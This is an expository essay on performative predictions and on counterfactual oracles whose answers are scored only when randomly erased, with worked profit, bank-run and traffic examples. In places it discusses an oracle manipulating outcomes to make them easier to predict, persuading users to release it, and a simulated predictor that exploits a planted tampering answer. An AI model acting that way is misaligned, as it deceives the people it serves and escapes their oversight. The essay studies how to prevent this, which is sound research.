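# Counterfactual predictions defined by an erasure event

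## Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcome it is about. A forecast of an election, a bank run or a company's profit is often performative, because the people who bring about the outcome read the forecast and act on it, whereas a forecast of tomorrow's rain has no effect on the weather. To be right about a performative question, a predictor (any person or machine that only answers questions about what will happen, called an "oracle" in much of the literature) must allow for the effect of its own answer. One proposed way around this is to define the answer by what happens on rare, random occasions when a device erases it before anyone reads it. People who have studied this proposal disagree about what such an answer means.

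The usual example is the stock market. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a highly trusted oracle that forecasts a rise in price. People buy because of the forecast, and the price goes up. If the oracle had forecast a fall, people would have sold and pushed the price down. Either forecast would have come true, so a long record of accurate forecasts gives an investor little evidence about whether the oracle had any information about the companies.

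A forecast's influence can also make it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, give the example of a traffic service that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to that route and fill it. Even in finance, it is not obvious whether a forecast's influence will make it more or less accurate. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely it is that a recognised oracle with real influence on the market will make self-defeating forecasts.

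### A company that would earn 6

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a paper about AI systems that can do nothing except answer questions, invented a small economy in which the effect of a forecast is known exactly. Each company has a profit that it makes when nobody sees the forecast. When the forecast is public, the company makes 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever figure the predictor announced. Take the company that would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast. Once the predictor announces a figure x, the company earns

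f(x) = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x = 4.2 + 0.6x.

The *reaction function* f gives the expected outcome for each prediction the predictor might announce. The figure of 6 is the *baseline*, the expected outcome when no one reads any prediction.

Now suppose the predictor announces the baseline. Investors and customers see a forecast of 6, and the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The forecast was too low, and it was too low because people read it. Announcing 7.8 instead does not help, since the company then earns 8.88. Announcing 8.88 brings 9.528. Each correction closes 40% of the remaining gap, and the chase ends only at the figure that reproduces itself. To find it, set x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 0.4x = 4.2 and x = 10.5. (Armstrong and O'Rourke give the 6 and the 7.8; the 10.5 is simply what their rule implies.)

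| Forecast that people read | What the company earns |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
| 0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

A *self-confirming prediction* is one that is correct once the predictor has announced it, so that x = f(x). Mathematicians call it a fixed point, and machine-learning researchers call it performatively stable. This example has exactly one.

The baseline, which is the company's profit when nobody reads a forecast, is not a value of the reaction function f, because f takes only announced numbers as input. In the table, a forecast of zero lowers the company's profit to 4.2, so it is not equivalent to silence. A forecast of 3 happens to produce the same profit as silence, but that forecast is wrong by half. The situation in which nobody reads a forecast therefore has to be specified separately, and much of the later argument is about how to do so.

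The correct forecast of the company's earnings is 6 if no one reads it and 10.5 if everyone does. The self-confirming forecast of 10.5 is 75% above the baseline, and the forecast itself causes the entire difference. Whether an investor should be pleased with a predictor that outputs 10.5 depends on what she wanted to know.

### A definition that mentions itself

In words, 10.5 is the best prediction of the profit given that the predictor announces that same prediction. This description refers to itself, because the circumstances it assumes include the number we are trying to find. Normally, we fix the circumstances first and then work out what will happen in them.

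x = f(x) is an ordinary equation, not a paradox, and school algebra is enough to solve it in the example. But solving it requires knowing f, which means knowing how readers would respond to forecasts that nobody has made. Stuart Armstrong, the paper's first author, who made the proposal discussed here, complained that unless we understand the structure of the world very well, we have no idea where the self-confirming prediction lies.

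There may also be several self-confirming predictions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a certain bank, with depositors reading the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw. They give a reaction function under which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming. An instruction to "be accurate once people have read you" does not determine which of the three the AI should publish. Sometimes there is no self-confirming prediction. If a traffic service can announce only "clear" or "jammed", and "clear" fills the road while "jammed" empties it, either announcement will turn out false.

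### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule measures how good a prediction is by assigning it a number once the outcome is known. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule *proper* if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting what she believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. For questions with a numerical answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke use the corresponding condition that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of the quantity. The standard example is negative squared error, −(F − o)², where F is the actual value of the quantity and o is the answer.

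Suppose the company's unread profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, so the honest estimate is 6. If the penalty is the square of the error, an answer of 6 always misses by 2 and has an average penalty of 4. An answer of 8 is exactly right half the time and misses by 4 the other half, so its average penalty is 8, which is worse than the honest estimate's. If the penalty were just the size of the error, every answer from 4 to 8 would have the same average penalty of 2, and a forecaster could say 8 without being penalized more than for saying 6.

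All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. When it does, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for probability forecasts, the report with the highest expected score is generally not self-confirming, even when exactly one self-confirming report exists.

The company example shows how this can happen. The expected squared error is the squared gap between the announced profit and the expected profit, plus the variance of the profit. Suppose that bigger forecasts make trading more volatile, so that the variance is 0.8 times the announced figure. If the predictor announces 10.5, the gap is zero but the variance adds a penalty of 8.4. If it announces 8, the expected profit is 9, and the penalty is 1 for the gap plus 6.4 for the variance, or 7.4 in total, which is the lowest possible. The predictor with the best expected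 score therefore announces 8 even though its own estimate is 9, because a calmer market is easier to forecast. With a share price, this is a nuisance. Armstrong and O'Rourke were concerned with a machine far cleverer than its users, which might find much stranger ways to make the world easy to predict, or might use its answers to persuade people to release it from confinement.

### Erasing the answer

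Armstrong proposes cutting the connection between answer and outcome on a few occasions and scoring the predictor only on those. After the predictor answers, a random draw independent of the answer decides whether an *erasure event*, E, occurs. If it does, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the real outcome, and awards the score. If E does not occur, as is usual, the predictor gets a reward of zero whatever happens, and people then read the answer. Since only the erased occasions count, the predictor does best by always giving the outcome it expects given erasure, written E(F|E). For the company, that is 6. Readers see 6 and the company goes on to earn 7.8, but the predictor has made no mistake, because 6 was its forecast of earnings if nobody read the answer. Armstrong interprets the prediction as what would have happened had we not seen it, and adds that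 there are "no loops in the definition". Unlike the 10.5, the 6 is calculated without using any announced figure.

### Given, do, and would have

The explanation of what the prediction means is harder to assess, because "if nobody reads the forecast, the company earns 6" can mean three different things. Pearl (2022), the computer scientist whose notation most of this literature uses, sorts causal questions into seeing (what can I learn about a disease from a symptom?), doing (if I take aspirin, will my headache go?) and imagining (what if I had acted differently?).

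*Conditioning* on an event means looking only at the cases in which it happened, which also brings in whatever tends to accompany it. Suppose there is no random draw, and people mostly stop reading forecasts during market panics. An analyst who collects the quarters in which nobody read the forecast will find average profits well below 6, because panics reduce both profits and readership. Her figure is a good estimate of what to expect on learning that nobody read the forecast, but a poor guide to what withholding the forecast would do.

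*Intervening*, written do(E), means bringing the event about from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as a process that overrides the usual causes of one variable and leaves the rest of the system running as before. For example, somebody locks the forecast in a drawer whether or not there is a panic, and the company earns 6. In a drug trial, a coin flip determines who gets the drug, replacing wealth, education and the other usual causes. The random draw in Armstrong's design works the same way. If it is independent of everything else, conditioning on erasure and intervening to erase should give the same number.

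A *counterfactual* describes how a past case would have gone if something about it had been different. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) defines it formally as the distribution of outcomes under one treatment among those who in fact received another. Its distinguishing feature is that it uses what actually happened. Suppose the predictor announced 6, everyone read the forecast, and the company earned 9.2 rather than the expected 7.8. The forecast accounts for 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 of the 9.2. The remaining 5.6 is 70% of what the company would have earned if nobody had read the forecast. The company was therefore having a better quarter than anyone knew, and would have earned 8 without the forecast being read.

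The predictor's advance estimate of expected profit given erasure is still 6. The 6 and the 8 are both correct, because the 6 is an average over all the quarters the predictor could not tell apart in advance, while the 8 is for this particular quarter, seen with hindsight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difference as one of order. For a counterfactual, one first updates on the observations, then makes the hypothetical change, and then works out the consequences, whereas for an intervention one makes the change first and the observations come from the changed world.

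### Four views

Armstrong thinks the predictor should answer for the case in which nobody reads its forecast, and that erasure gives this case a clear meaning. A rival view holds that people who will read a forecast want one that is true after they have read it, so the predictor should look for the 10.5, or for the best such figure if there are several. Others regard erasure as a way of choosing training data, because it supplies examples that the predictor's answers could not have influenced, and they think talk of counterfactuals adds little to that. A fourth view keeps the counterfactual but does not use erasure. Given a causal model of the market, one can set "nobody reads the forecast" inside the model and compute the 6.

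They disagree on four points. The first is whether a probability given erasure amounts to a claim about what would have happened, given the gap between 6 and 8 above. The second is what else remains in the erased case, such as other people's forecasts or the public's knowledge that this one is missing. The third is whether a predictor whose own computation is part of the world it describes can coherently describe that world without its answer. The fourth is practical, and concerns when anyone should want a forecast of 6 for a company that will earn 7.8 once they have been told the forecast.

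## The case for erasure: asking what happens if nobody reads the answer

Armstrong's design rewards the predictor for accuracy only when its answer had no chance to influence anything, so the predictor does not have to overlook its own influence. A few lines of algebra show that the best answer about the company is then 6, and they also show which assumptions this result needs.

### From the reward to the answer

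As before, F is the company's profit and o is the predictor's answer. The predictor commits to o, and only then does a random device decide whether the erasure event E occurs, say on one occasion in a hundred. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is the scoring rule and I_E equals 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it does not. (E on its own stands for the event, and E(...) with brackets stands for an expected value.) A predictor that maximizes its expected reward ranks the possible answers by

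E(R | o) = P(E | o) × E(S(F, o) | E, o).

The occasions on which people read the answer have dropped out, since they contribute zero whatever the predictor says and whatever the company earns.

The device ignores the answer, so P(E | o) is just P(E), or 0.01. That multiplies the expected reward of every answer by the same factor and cannot change their ranking. What remains is the expected score within the erased cases. In those cases nobody acts on the answer, so the profit has the same distribution whichever answer the predictor gave, and in particular

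E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o.

With squared error as the scoring rule, the expected score in the erased cases is therefore

−(E(F | E) − o)² − Var(F | E),

where Var is the variance. No answer can change the variance, so the predictor does best by making the bracket zero. It answers o = E(F | E).

If Armstrong had instead rewarded accuracy on the answers that were read, the expected score would have been −(E(F | o) − o)² − Var(F | o). The answer would then affect both the profit it has to match and how much that profit varies. A self-confirming prediction has to solve o = E(F | o), which has o on both sides, whereas o = E(F | E) has it only on the left.

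Suppose again that the company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8 if nobody reads the forecast, and that the variance is 0.8 times the announced figure if people do read it.

| Answer | Average penalty, scoring the read cases | Average penalty, scoring the erased cases |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.04 | 4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 8 |
| 10.5 | 8.4 | 24.25 |

Scoring the read cases rewards an answer of 8, as before, while scoring the erased cases rewards 6.

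Conditioning on erasure also gives a question exactly one correct prediction, whereas a question can have several self-confirming predictions or none. The bank in Oesterheld and colleagues' example had three self-confirming forecasts, and the traffic service that could report only "clear" or "jammed" had none. But there is one probability that depositors will run on the bank if the newspaper prints no forecast, and one probability that the road will jam if the service reports nothing. A proper scoring rule, applied to the erased cases, rewards the predictor for reporting these probabilities.

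The chance that the device erases an answer doesn't affect which answer is best, as long as that chance is above zero. At zero, no answer earns a reward. If erasures are rare, people can read nearly every answer, but the predictor gets few scores to learn from.

The derivation also deals with one question at a time. If rewards added up over many quarters, a misleading answer that people read in spring could make the autumn market easier to predict. If the device then erased the autumn answer, the spring answer would have affected the reward. So Armstrong makes the reward *episodic*, meaning that the reward for each question depends only on that question. When he announced the work in *Oracle paper*, a commenter asked whether this was just assuming that the AI would "play nice". He replied that people write the reward function, so they can in theory write an episodic one, and they can train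 the predictor in separate episodes too. The reward I_E × S(F, o) is episodic in this sense, but the derivation cannot show whether training on it yields a predictor that pursues nothing beyond the episode.

### The same definition without a reward

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward or a simple sequence predictor would do. Armstrong answered in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) that a sequence predictor is enough.

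A sequence predictor takes in a series of observations and predicts the next one. The history so far, h, includes the earlier predictions and a record of earlier erasures. The new prediction is x, and the observation that comes next is y. When the system erases x, it adds a message, e, to the history. The predictor must always give its best prediction of y from h with e attached, even though e usually does not arrive. If the system sends no such message, a predictor with a causal model of the world can instead condition on erasure within that model.

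This version has no reward. The predictor's task is to output E(F | E), the same value that a reward-maximizer outputs in the derivation above. The definition therefore does not depend on any theory of what motivates the predictor, which helps if the predictor is a person or a machine trained only to predict.

Armstrong states the condition that the sequence version needs, and it is the same one that the derivation used:

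P(y | h, e, x) = P(y | h, e, x′) for all y, h, x and x′.

Once the system has erased the prediction, what happens next does not depend on what the prediction was. Armstrong calls this having no information leakage. An answer can normally affect the outcome only if people read it, and erasure is supposed to prevent that. The protocol also bars users from asking again after an erasure.

Suppose a technician who maintains the automatic scorer can see the stored answers and trades on them, even in the supposedly erased case. If her trading adds a tenth of the predicted figure, x, to the company's profit, the company earns 6 + 0.1x. The prediction is then correct when x = 6 + 0.1x, which gives about 6.67. The prediction affects the profit again, but this weak leak only moves the answer from 6 to about 6.67. If the leak added nine-tenths of the predicted figure, the answer would be 60. Information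 can also leak without anyone seeing the answer. If larger figures take longer to compute, a trader who times the machine learns something about the answer from the delay.

Armstrong (2016), in *Three Oracle designs*, presented an early draft of the proposal under the name "Counterfactually Unread Agent" and concluded that the design is robust to a slightly imperfect implementation. The arithmetic supports this conclusion when the leak is weak. The strength of a leak depends on the building, the staff and the market, so someone has to check them.

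The condition allows erasure itself to affect what happens. If traders panic whenever a forecast fails to appear, the condition still holds as long as they panic equally whichever forecast was erased. "No leakage" guarantees only that the answer is not part of the circumstances it describes.

### Acting as if nobody will read it

Armstrong had used the same reasoning before he proposed erasure. The post *an oracle standard trick* recommends sending the output of any question-answering AI through a random process as a default precaution, so that the AI acts as if its message would never be read.

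To see how this works, imagine that the message travels down a wire through a noisy gas. Almost always it gets through. There is an absurdly small chance, though, that the gas molecules happen to move in just the way that wipes out the signal and replaces it with random noise. Call that event X. The designers give the AI a constant reward C in every case where X does not happen, and a reward u that depends on what the AI does in the cases where X happens. Its expected reward is

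P(not X) × C + P(X) × E(u | X).

If the AI cannot affect the chance of X, its actions cannot change the first term, so the best actions are the ones that are best given X, however small P(X) is.

Several commenters took this for a way of planting a false belief, and one of them thought that a machine which believes one thing and acts on another was a "remarkably bad idea". Armstrong insisted that the beliefs stay accurate and only the rewards change. He gave the example of a machine that we want to act as if a fair coin had a two-thirds chance of landing heads. We could build in the wrong probability, but the more the machine studied the coin, the closer its estimate would come to one half. If we instead left its beliefs alone and doubled its reward whenever the coin landed heads, it would act as if the chance were two-thirds however much it learned.

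Erasure does the same with more extreme weights, 1 for the erased cases and 0 for the read ones. A predictor in Armstrong's design can accurately estimate that the chance of erasure is 1% and that the company will earn 7.8 if people read its answer of 6. It still answers 6, because that answer has the highest expected reward. Nobody has deceived it, and learning more about its situation gives it no reason to change the answer.

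The older device, the noisy wire, relied on an event so improbable that no one would ever see it, so no one could give the part of the reward that depended on it or check an answer against what happened. It was only an argument about how an already capable machine would reason. An erasure with a one-in-a-hundred chance happens regularly, so people can train a system with this design and grade its answers.

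### One number with two uses

The predictor answers before the random draw, so it gives the same figure whether or not erasure follows. If the device erases the 6, the 6 was an ordinary forecast, and the scorer can compare it with what the company earned. If people read the 6, it was a forecast for a case that did not occur, and they have to remember that it does not predict what will happen.

Claims about what would have happened are usually hard to check, but Armstrong's design makes them checkable on average. Suppose a predictor issues 1,000 forecasts and the device erases 1 in 10. The roughly 100 erased forecasts get a score. Since the device picked them at random after the predictor had answered, they are a fair sample of all 1,000. If they missed by 2 on average, the other 900 would also have missed by about 2 on average if the device had erased them. Doctors similarly use the control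 group in a drug trial to learn how the treated patients would have fared, on average, without the drug.

If nothing leaked, a predictor cannot have built a good record on erased forecasts by moving the market. This is an advantage over the trusted stock-market oracle, whose record could have come from its influence alone.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which proposes a variant of Armstrong's design, points out that scoring only unread answers is especially valuable when we ask a predictor to identify future risks. We want people to act on its warnings and prevent the harm, but scoring read answers would penalize every warning that succeeded this way. If a predictor forecasts that a dam will fail in March and engineers repair it in February, the forecast is wrong. Under Armstrong's rule, that forecast earns a reward of zero, like every other read answer. The predictor's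 score comes from the cases where nobody saw the warning, and in those cases the warning is correct if the dam was really going to fail.

### Two companies with the same self-confirming forecast

Armstrong concedes that counterfactuals are "conceptually tricky" but maintains that what an erasure predictor does is easier to understand than what an ordinary sequence predictor does. The ordinary one searches for a self-confirming prediction, which tells us little about the world unless we already know how the world responds to predictions. To understand the erasure predictor, we only have to imagine what would happen if nobody read its answer.

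The company that would earn 6 without any publicity has a self-confirming prediction of 10.5. Suppose a second company, whose investors pay less attention to forecasts, earns 70% of its baseline of 10.5 plus 30% of the announced figure. If the predictor announces 10.5, this company earns 7.35 + 3.15 = 10.5, so its self-confirming prediction is also 10.5. An investor who sees only these two forecasts cannot tell which company would earn 10.5 without any publicity and which would earn 6. She could if she knew how strongly each company's profit responds to forecasts, but then she would have less need of a predictor. With the erasure-conditional predictions, which are 6 for the first company and 10.5 for the second, she can distinguish them without that knowledge.

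I think Armstrong is right that the figure of 6 is easier to understand, but it isn't easier to use for every purpose. If the investor wants to know what the first company will earn once everyone has read that prediction, she still needs the reaction function to get to 7.8.

Armstrong also suggests comparing the prediction that assumes erasure with the one that does not. The difference between them shows how far the prediction is "potentially manipulative". It is 10.5 − 6 = 4.5 for the first company and zero for the second.

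That difference is a useful warning sign but a rough measurement. The 4.5 is the effect of announcing 10.5, while announcing 6 raises the first company's profit by only 1.8. A difference of zero does not mean that forecasts cannot affect profit, since the second company would earn 7.35 + 6 = 13.35 if the predictor announced 20. If there are several self-confirming predictions, the difference also depends on which one the predictor finds.

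A more direct way to measure the effect of the forecasts that people read, without computing a self-confirming prediction, is to compare average profits over many quarters. The effect is the company's average profit when people read the answer minus its average profit when the device erased it. For the first company, this is about 7.8 − 6 = 1.8.

### Two small experiments

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design in their invented economy of 26 companies. Their predictor was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. As training went on, the network's error went to zero in the erased cases, but not in the cases where people read the forecast.

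The size of the remaining error follows from the rule of the economy. A fully trained network forecasts a company's baseline, B, which is what the company would earn if nobody read the forecast. Once the forecast is public, the company earns 0.7B + 0.6B = 1.3B, so the forecast is too low by 0.3B, or about 23% of actual earnings for any baseline above zero. The largest company, with a baseline of 25, earns 32.5. If the baselines are the whole numbers from 0 to 25, the average of B² is 212.5, and the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. More training cannot reduce this error, because the network already forecasts the baseline, which is what the reward trains it to forecast.

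Armstrong later wrote a simulation with a less convenient reaction function. The predictor announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the outcome is a random number whose average is f(x). The function has two self-confirming points, at −2 and 4. The point at 4 is attractive, so a predictor that starts nearby and keeps correcting its forecast towards the observed outcomes will approach it. If the same predictor starts near −2, it will move away from that point.

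He first tried a predictor that doesn't account for its own influence. It starts with a random number and then announces the average of all the outcomes so far. He ran it 1,000 times, for 10,000 steps each. It ended up at 4 in 69.3% of the runs, and in the other 30.7% it fell to −5, the lowest number allowed, and stayed there. Where it ends up depends largely on where it starts. Corrections lead downwards between −5 and −2, which is three-tenths of the range, so these are roughly the proportions to expect if the starting number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range.

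Neither forecast is very accurate. A forecast of 4 equals the average outcome, but the outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, so the mean squared error is 16. When the forecast is −5, the outcome is −8, so the squared error is 9. The predictor's errors were smaller while it was still learning than after it had settled.

A predictor that does allow for its influence can do worse in another way. Armstrong hid a cheating answer near 2.5 to represent getting perfect accuracy by tampering with the set-up or tricking people. He let another predictor try all 101 values from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1, then keep the one with the smallest average error. The predictor found the cheating answer and repeated it for the rest of the run.

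The erasure predictor uses the same averaging rule as the blind one, but on different data. Each turn has a 1 in 10 chance of erasure, and the predictor averages only the outcomes of the erased turns. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* starts from this idea of keeping the rule and changing the data, and treats an erasure as the selection of an episode for training. In the simulation, erasure replaces any number the predictor gives with 0. Since f(0) = 1, the outcomes of the erased turns average 1, and the predictor's estimate quickly converges to 1. The cheating answer, 2.5, gives the predictor no advantage because it is never released on the turns that count.

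Armstrong writes this predictor's expected loss as (x − 1)² and reports that it converges to zero. The full expected squared error is (x − 1)² + 1, because outcomes after an announcement of 0 have a variance of 1. The extra 1 is the same for every x, so the best answer is still 1, but even that answer has an expected squared error of 1. The network in the invented economy could reach zero error because the companies' baselines had no randomness.

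In both experiments the programmer decided what happens when nobody reads the forecast. In the simulation he treated silence as an announcement of zero, although the two differed for the company that would earn 6. The experiments confirm that a simple learner finds E(F | E) when the independence condition holds exactly, but they provide no evidence about how closely it would hold in a real market. On the nine turns out of ten when users see the simulated predictor's forecast of 1, the outcome averages 2.

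## The case for self-confirming predictions: asking what happens once the answer is read

People usually ask for a forecast because they mean to act on it. An investor who is about to read a profit forecast wants it to hold in the quarter after she reads it, and an accurate forecast for a quarter in which she never read it is less useful to her. On this view, the loop in x = f(x) is harmless because it is part of the question she asked. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by what they learn, so its influence does not need correcting, and an answer that assumes its own deletion describes the wrong world. Oesterheld and colleagues add that if a forecast is far from self-confirming, the real probability may be much higher or lower than the reported one, and a reader who relies on the report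 will plan badly.

None of this helps the investor if most questions have no self-confirming answer.

### Morgenstern's doubt and a crossing line

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false. Suppose a ministry forecasts a wheat shortage. Farmers plant more wheat, and the shortage never comes. If the ministry then forecasts a glut, they plant less. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts how Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, replied in 1954. They used fixed-point theorems from topology to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be right about it.

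For a single probability, the proof uses the fact that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose f is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The gap f(x) − x equals f(0) at x = 0, which cannot be negative, and f(1) − 1 at x = 1, which cannot be positive. Since the gap is also continuous, it must be zero for some x from 0 to 1, and at that point f(x) = x.

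Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example shows this. If the newspaper predicts a 0% chance of a run, the real chance under their formula is 8.1%, and if it predicts 100%, the real chance is 94.6%. The curve therefore starts above the diagonal and ends below it, and in this case it crosses three times.

The proof also covers forecasts that defeat themselves. The traffic service that could announce only "clear" or "jammed" was always wrong. Suppose instead that it announces a probability x of a jam, and drivers respond gradually, so that the real probability is 1 − x. Raising the forecast then lowers the real probability by the same amount, but a forecast of 50% is still correct. Morgenstern was right that readers can react against a forecast, but if their reaction varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will be correct.

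When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the crossing argument. Both proofs show only that a self-confirming prediction exists, not how to find it or whether it will be informative. For example, a driver learns very little from a self-confirming forecast that gives a 50% chance of a jam.

### When readers act on a threshold

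The assumption of continuity often fails. Perdomo uses the example of school counsellors, who often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a fixed cut-off. Suppose a student graduates with probability 0.5 if left alone and 0.7 with a counsellor's help, and the school helps everyone with a forecast below 0.6. Any forecast below 0.6 then makes the actual probability 0.7, and any forecast of 0.6 or more makes it 0.5. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so no single forecast is self-confirming.

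A predictor can avoid this problem by choosing between two forecasts at random. It announces 0.6 for half of such students and a figure just below 0.6 for the other half. Half of them get help, so on average they graduate with probability 0.6, almost exactly the average forecast. Perdomo shows that a method like this always works, however people react, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits.

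His standard of accuracy uses a list of tests. Each test is a rule c that gives every case a weight, depending on what the predictor knows about the person and on the forecast it issued. The predictor passes if, for every test on the list, the average of

c × (outcome − forecast)

is close to zero. With a single test that weights everyone equally, this requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome, which Perdomo identifies as the guarantee that the 1954 papers considered. A test that counts only students from one district with forecasts near 0.6 requires a match within that group. A predictor that passes a rich list of such tests is *multicalibrated*.

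To pass them, the predictor learns from forecasts that people have read and reacted to, one case at a time. Before each new forecast, it adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast) for every figure it might announce, giving more weight to past cases that resemble the present one and to past forecasts close to that figure. It then looks for the figure at which this total is zero. If the total is positive even at 1, its forecasts have been too low, and it announces 1. If the total is negative even at 0, it announces 0. Otherwise, a simple search finds where the total changes sign between 0 and 1. Perdomo takes this procedure from earlier work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues.

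The crossing argument applies here too, except that the total now varies continuously because the designer chose weights that do, whether or not the readers' behaviour does. At a figure where the weighted errors balance, neither outcome can systematically add to the errors already there, so the accumulated error grows only with the square root of the number of cases, and the average error shrinks. At the end, the predictor keeps all the forecasting rules it used along the way and picks one at random for each new case.

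Perdomo's bound gives a rough estimate of how long this takes. With one test, outcomes between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the average error is at most about 0.08 after 10,000 cases and 0.008 after a million. Collecting that many cases is slow for a company that reports four times a year, but quite practical for a school system or a hospital.

### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo has doubts about the predictors he shows how to build. In his example, a forecast of x makes an event happen with probability x + 0.01 if x is at most 0.5, and x − 0.01 if x is higher, so the only jump is at 0.5. A predictor that alternates at random between 0.5 and a figure just above it passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast, but its mean squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, giving a squared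 error of 0.01. A forecast of 1 does equally well, since the event then happens 99% of the time.

From this Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. His example supports the claim that matching is not enough better than it supports the claim that predictors should steer. Armstrong and O'Rorke's original worry was a machine that makes the world easier to predict. Squared error also doesn't determine which way to steer. If the event is a bank run, announcing 0 saves the bank and announcing 1 destroys it, yet both forecasts get the same score. Somebody would have to add a preference about outcomes, which the predictor would then pursue through its forecasts.

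### Three true answers for one founder

The same difficulty arises among forecasts that are exactly right. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and everyone's effort and money depend on it. Announcing 0.1 makes the probability of success 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. A forecast of 0.8 would also be correct, but it is unstable. After a forecast of 0.79, the real probability is slightly below 0.79, and an oracle that kept correcting itself would move down to 0.1.

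Requiring accuracy leaves only these three figures. The oracle has to choose among them, and its choice is an act because it largely determines whether the company survives. The founder's question gives no rule for choosing, and a squared-error score wouldn't help much either. At a self-confirming probability p, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the forecast of 0.8 and 0.09 for each of the other two. Those two therefore tie, although one makes her success probable and the other her failure. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to bend any tie-breaking rule towards outcomes it prefers.

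*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with far more than three true answers. A marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time, and the announced probability of a step to the right becomes the real probability, as long as it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is self-confirming. In every hundred steps, a predictor that always announces 3/4 will move the marker a net distance of about 50 steps to the right, and one that always announces 1/4 will move it about as far to the left. Both predictors are perfectly calibrated, so checking only the accuracy of their forecasts would not reveal that each one controls where the marker goes.

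### Reporting a set

Heitzig's remedy removes the oracle's choice while preserving its influence. The oracle reports a set C of probabilities instead of a single probability. The reaction function f therefore takes sets as input, and f(C) is the probability of success once people have read C. The empty set counts as a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline probability.

Requiring only that the outcome land inside the reported set, so that f(C) belongs to C, is too weak. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 can both meet this condition, so the choice between them remains. The useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1" also meets it.

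So Heitzig asks for more. A founder who reads C may narrow it down. She might decide that the top of the range sounds right and act as if the oracle had announced only that. Nothing in the answer tells her not to, so the answer should stay true whatever part of it she adopts. Write R(C) for the collection of all the outcomes f(C′) that can follow when readers adopt some sub-answer C′ contained in C. Heitzig requires

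R(C) = C.

Every sub-answer leads back into the set, and the set contains nothing that no sub-answer could bring about.

Many sets may satisfy this equation, and Heitzig takes the smallest. A smallest one exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, because a larger C has more sub-answers and so R(C) can only grow with C. To prove this, call a set *safe* if R(C) lies inside C. The full range from 0 to 1 is safe, so there is at least one safe set. Let M be the overlap of all the safe sets. Since M lies inside every safe set C, R(M) lies inside R(C), which lies inside C. So R(M) lies inside every safe set and therefore inside M, which makes M safe. Applying R once more shows that R(M) is safe too, so M lies inside R(M). Each contains the other, so R(M) = M.

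This proof does not assume that f is continuous. The answer is never empty, because refusing to answer is a sub-answer of every answer, so every solution contains the baseline. If the forecast has no influence, the set shrinks to the ordinary single prediction.

### The company that would earn 6, again

The smallest set can have gaps, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may report only intervals. He proves that their answer runs from the baseline to the self-confirming value reached by starting at the baseline and correcting repeatedly. He assumes that the reaction to a single figure is continuous and never decreases as the figure rises, and that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the span of reactions to the individual figures in it.

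The company's reaction function, f(x) = 4.2 + 0.6x, is continuous and increasing. Heitzig states the result for probabilities, but it also applies to profits within fixed limits, say from 0 to 20, because any forecast within those limits leads to a profit within them. The example doesn't specify how investors respond to a range, but his last condition holds if we assume they respond as they would to its midpoint. We must also assume that a refusal to answer has the same effect as a forecast that nobody reads, which gives a baseline of 6.

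| Step | Interval so far | Profit if investors adopt the top figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 only | 7.8 |
| 2 | 6 to 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 6 to 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 4 | 6 to 9.53 | 9.92 |
| limit | 6 to 10.5 | 10.5 |

At each step the oracle finds a sub-answer that leads outside the interval and stretches the interval to cover the result. When the oracle had to name one figure, each announcement changed the result, which produced the sequence 6, 7.8, 8.88. Here each new figure extends the answer instead of replacing it, and the process stops at 10.5 because no reading of "6 to 10.5" leads out of it. If investors act on the midpoint, 8.25, the company earns 9.15, which is inside the interval, so the announcement is true.

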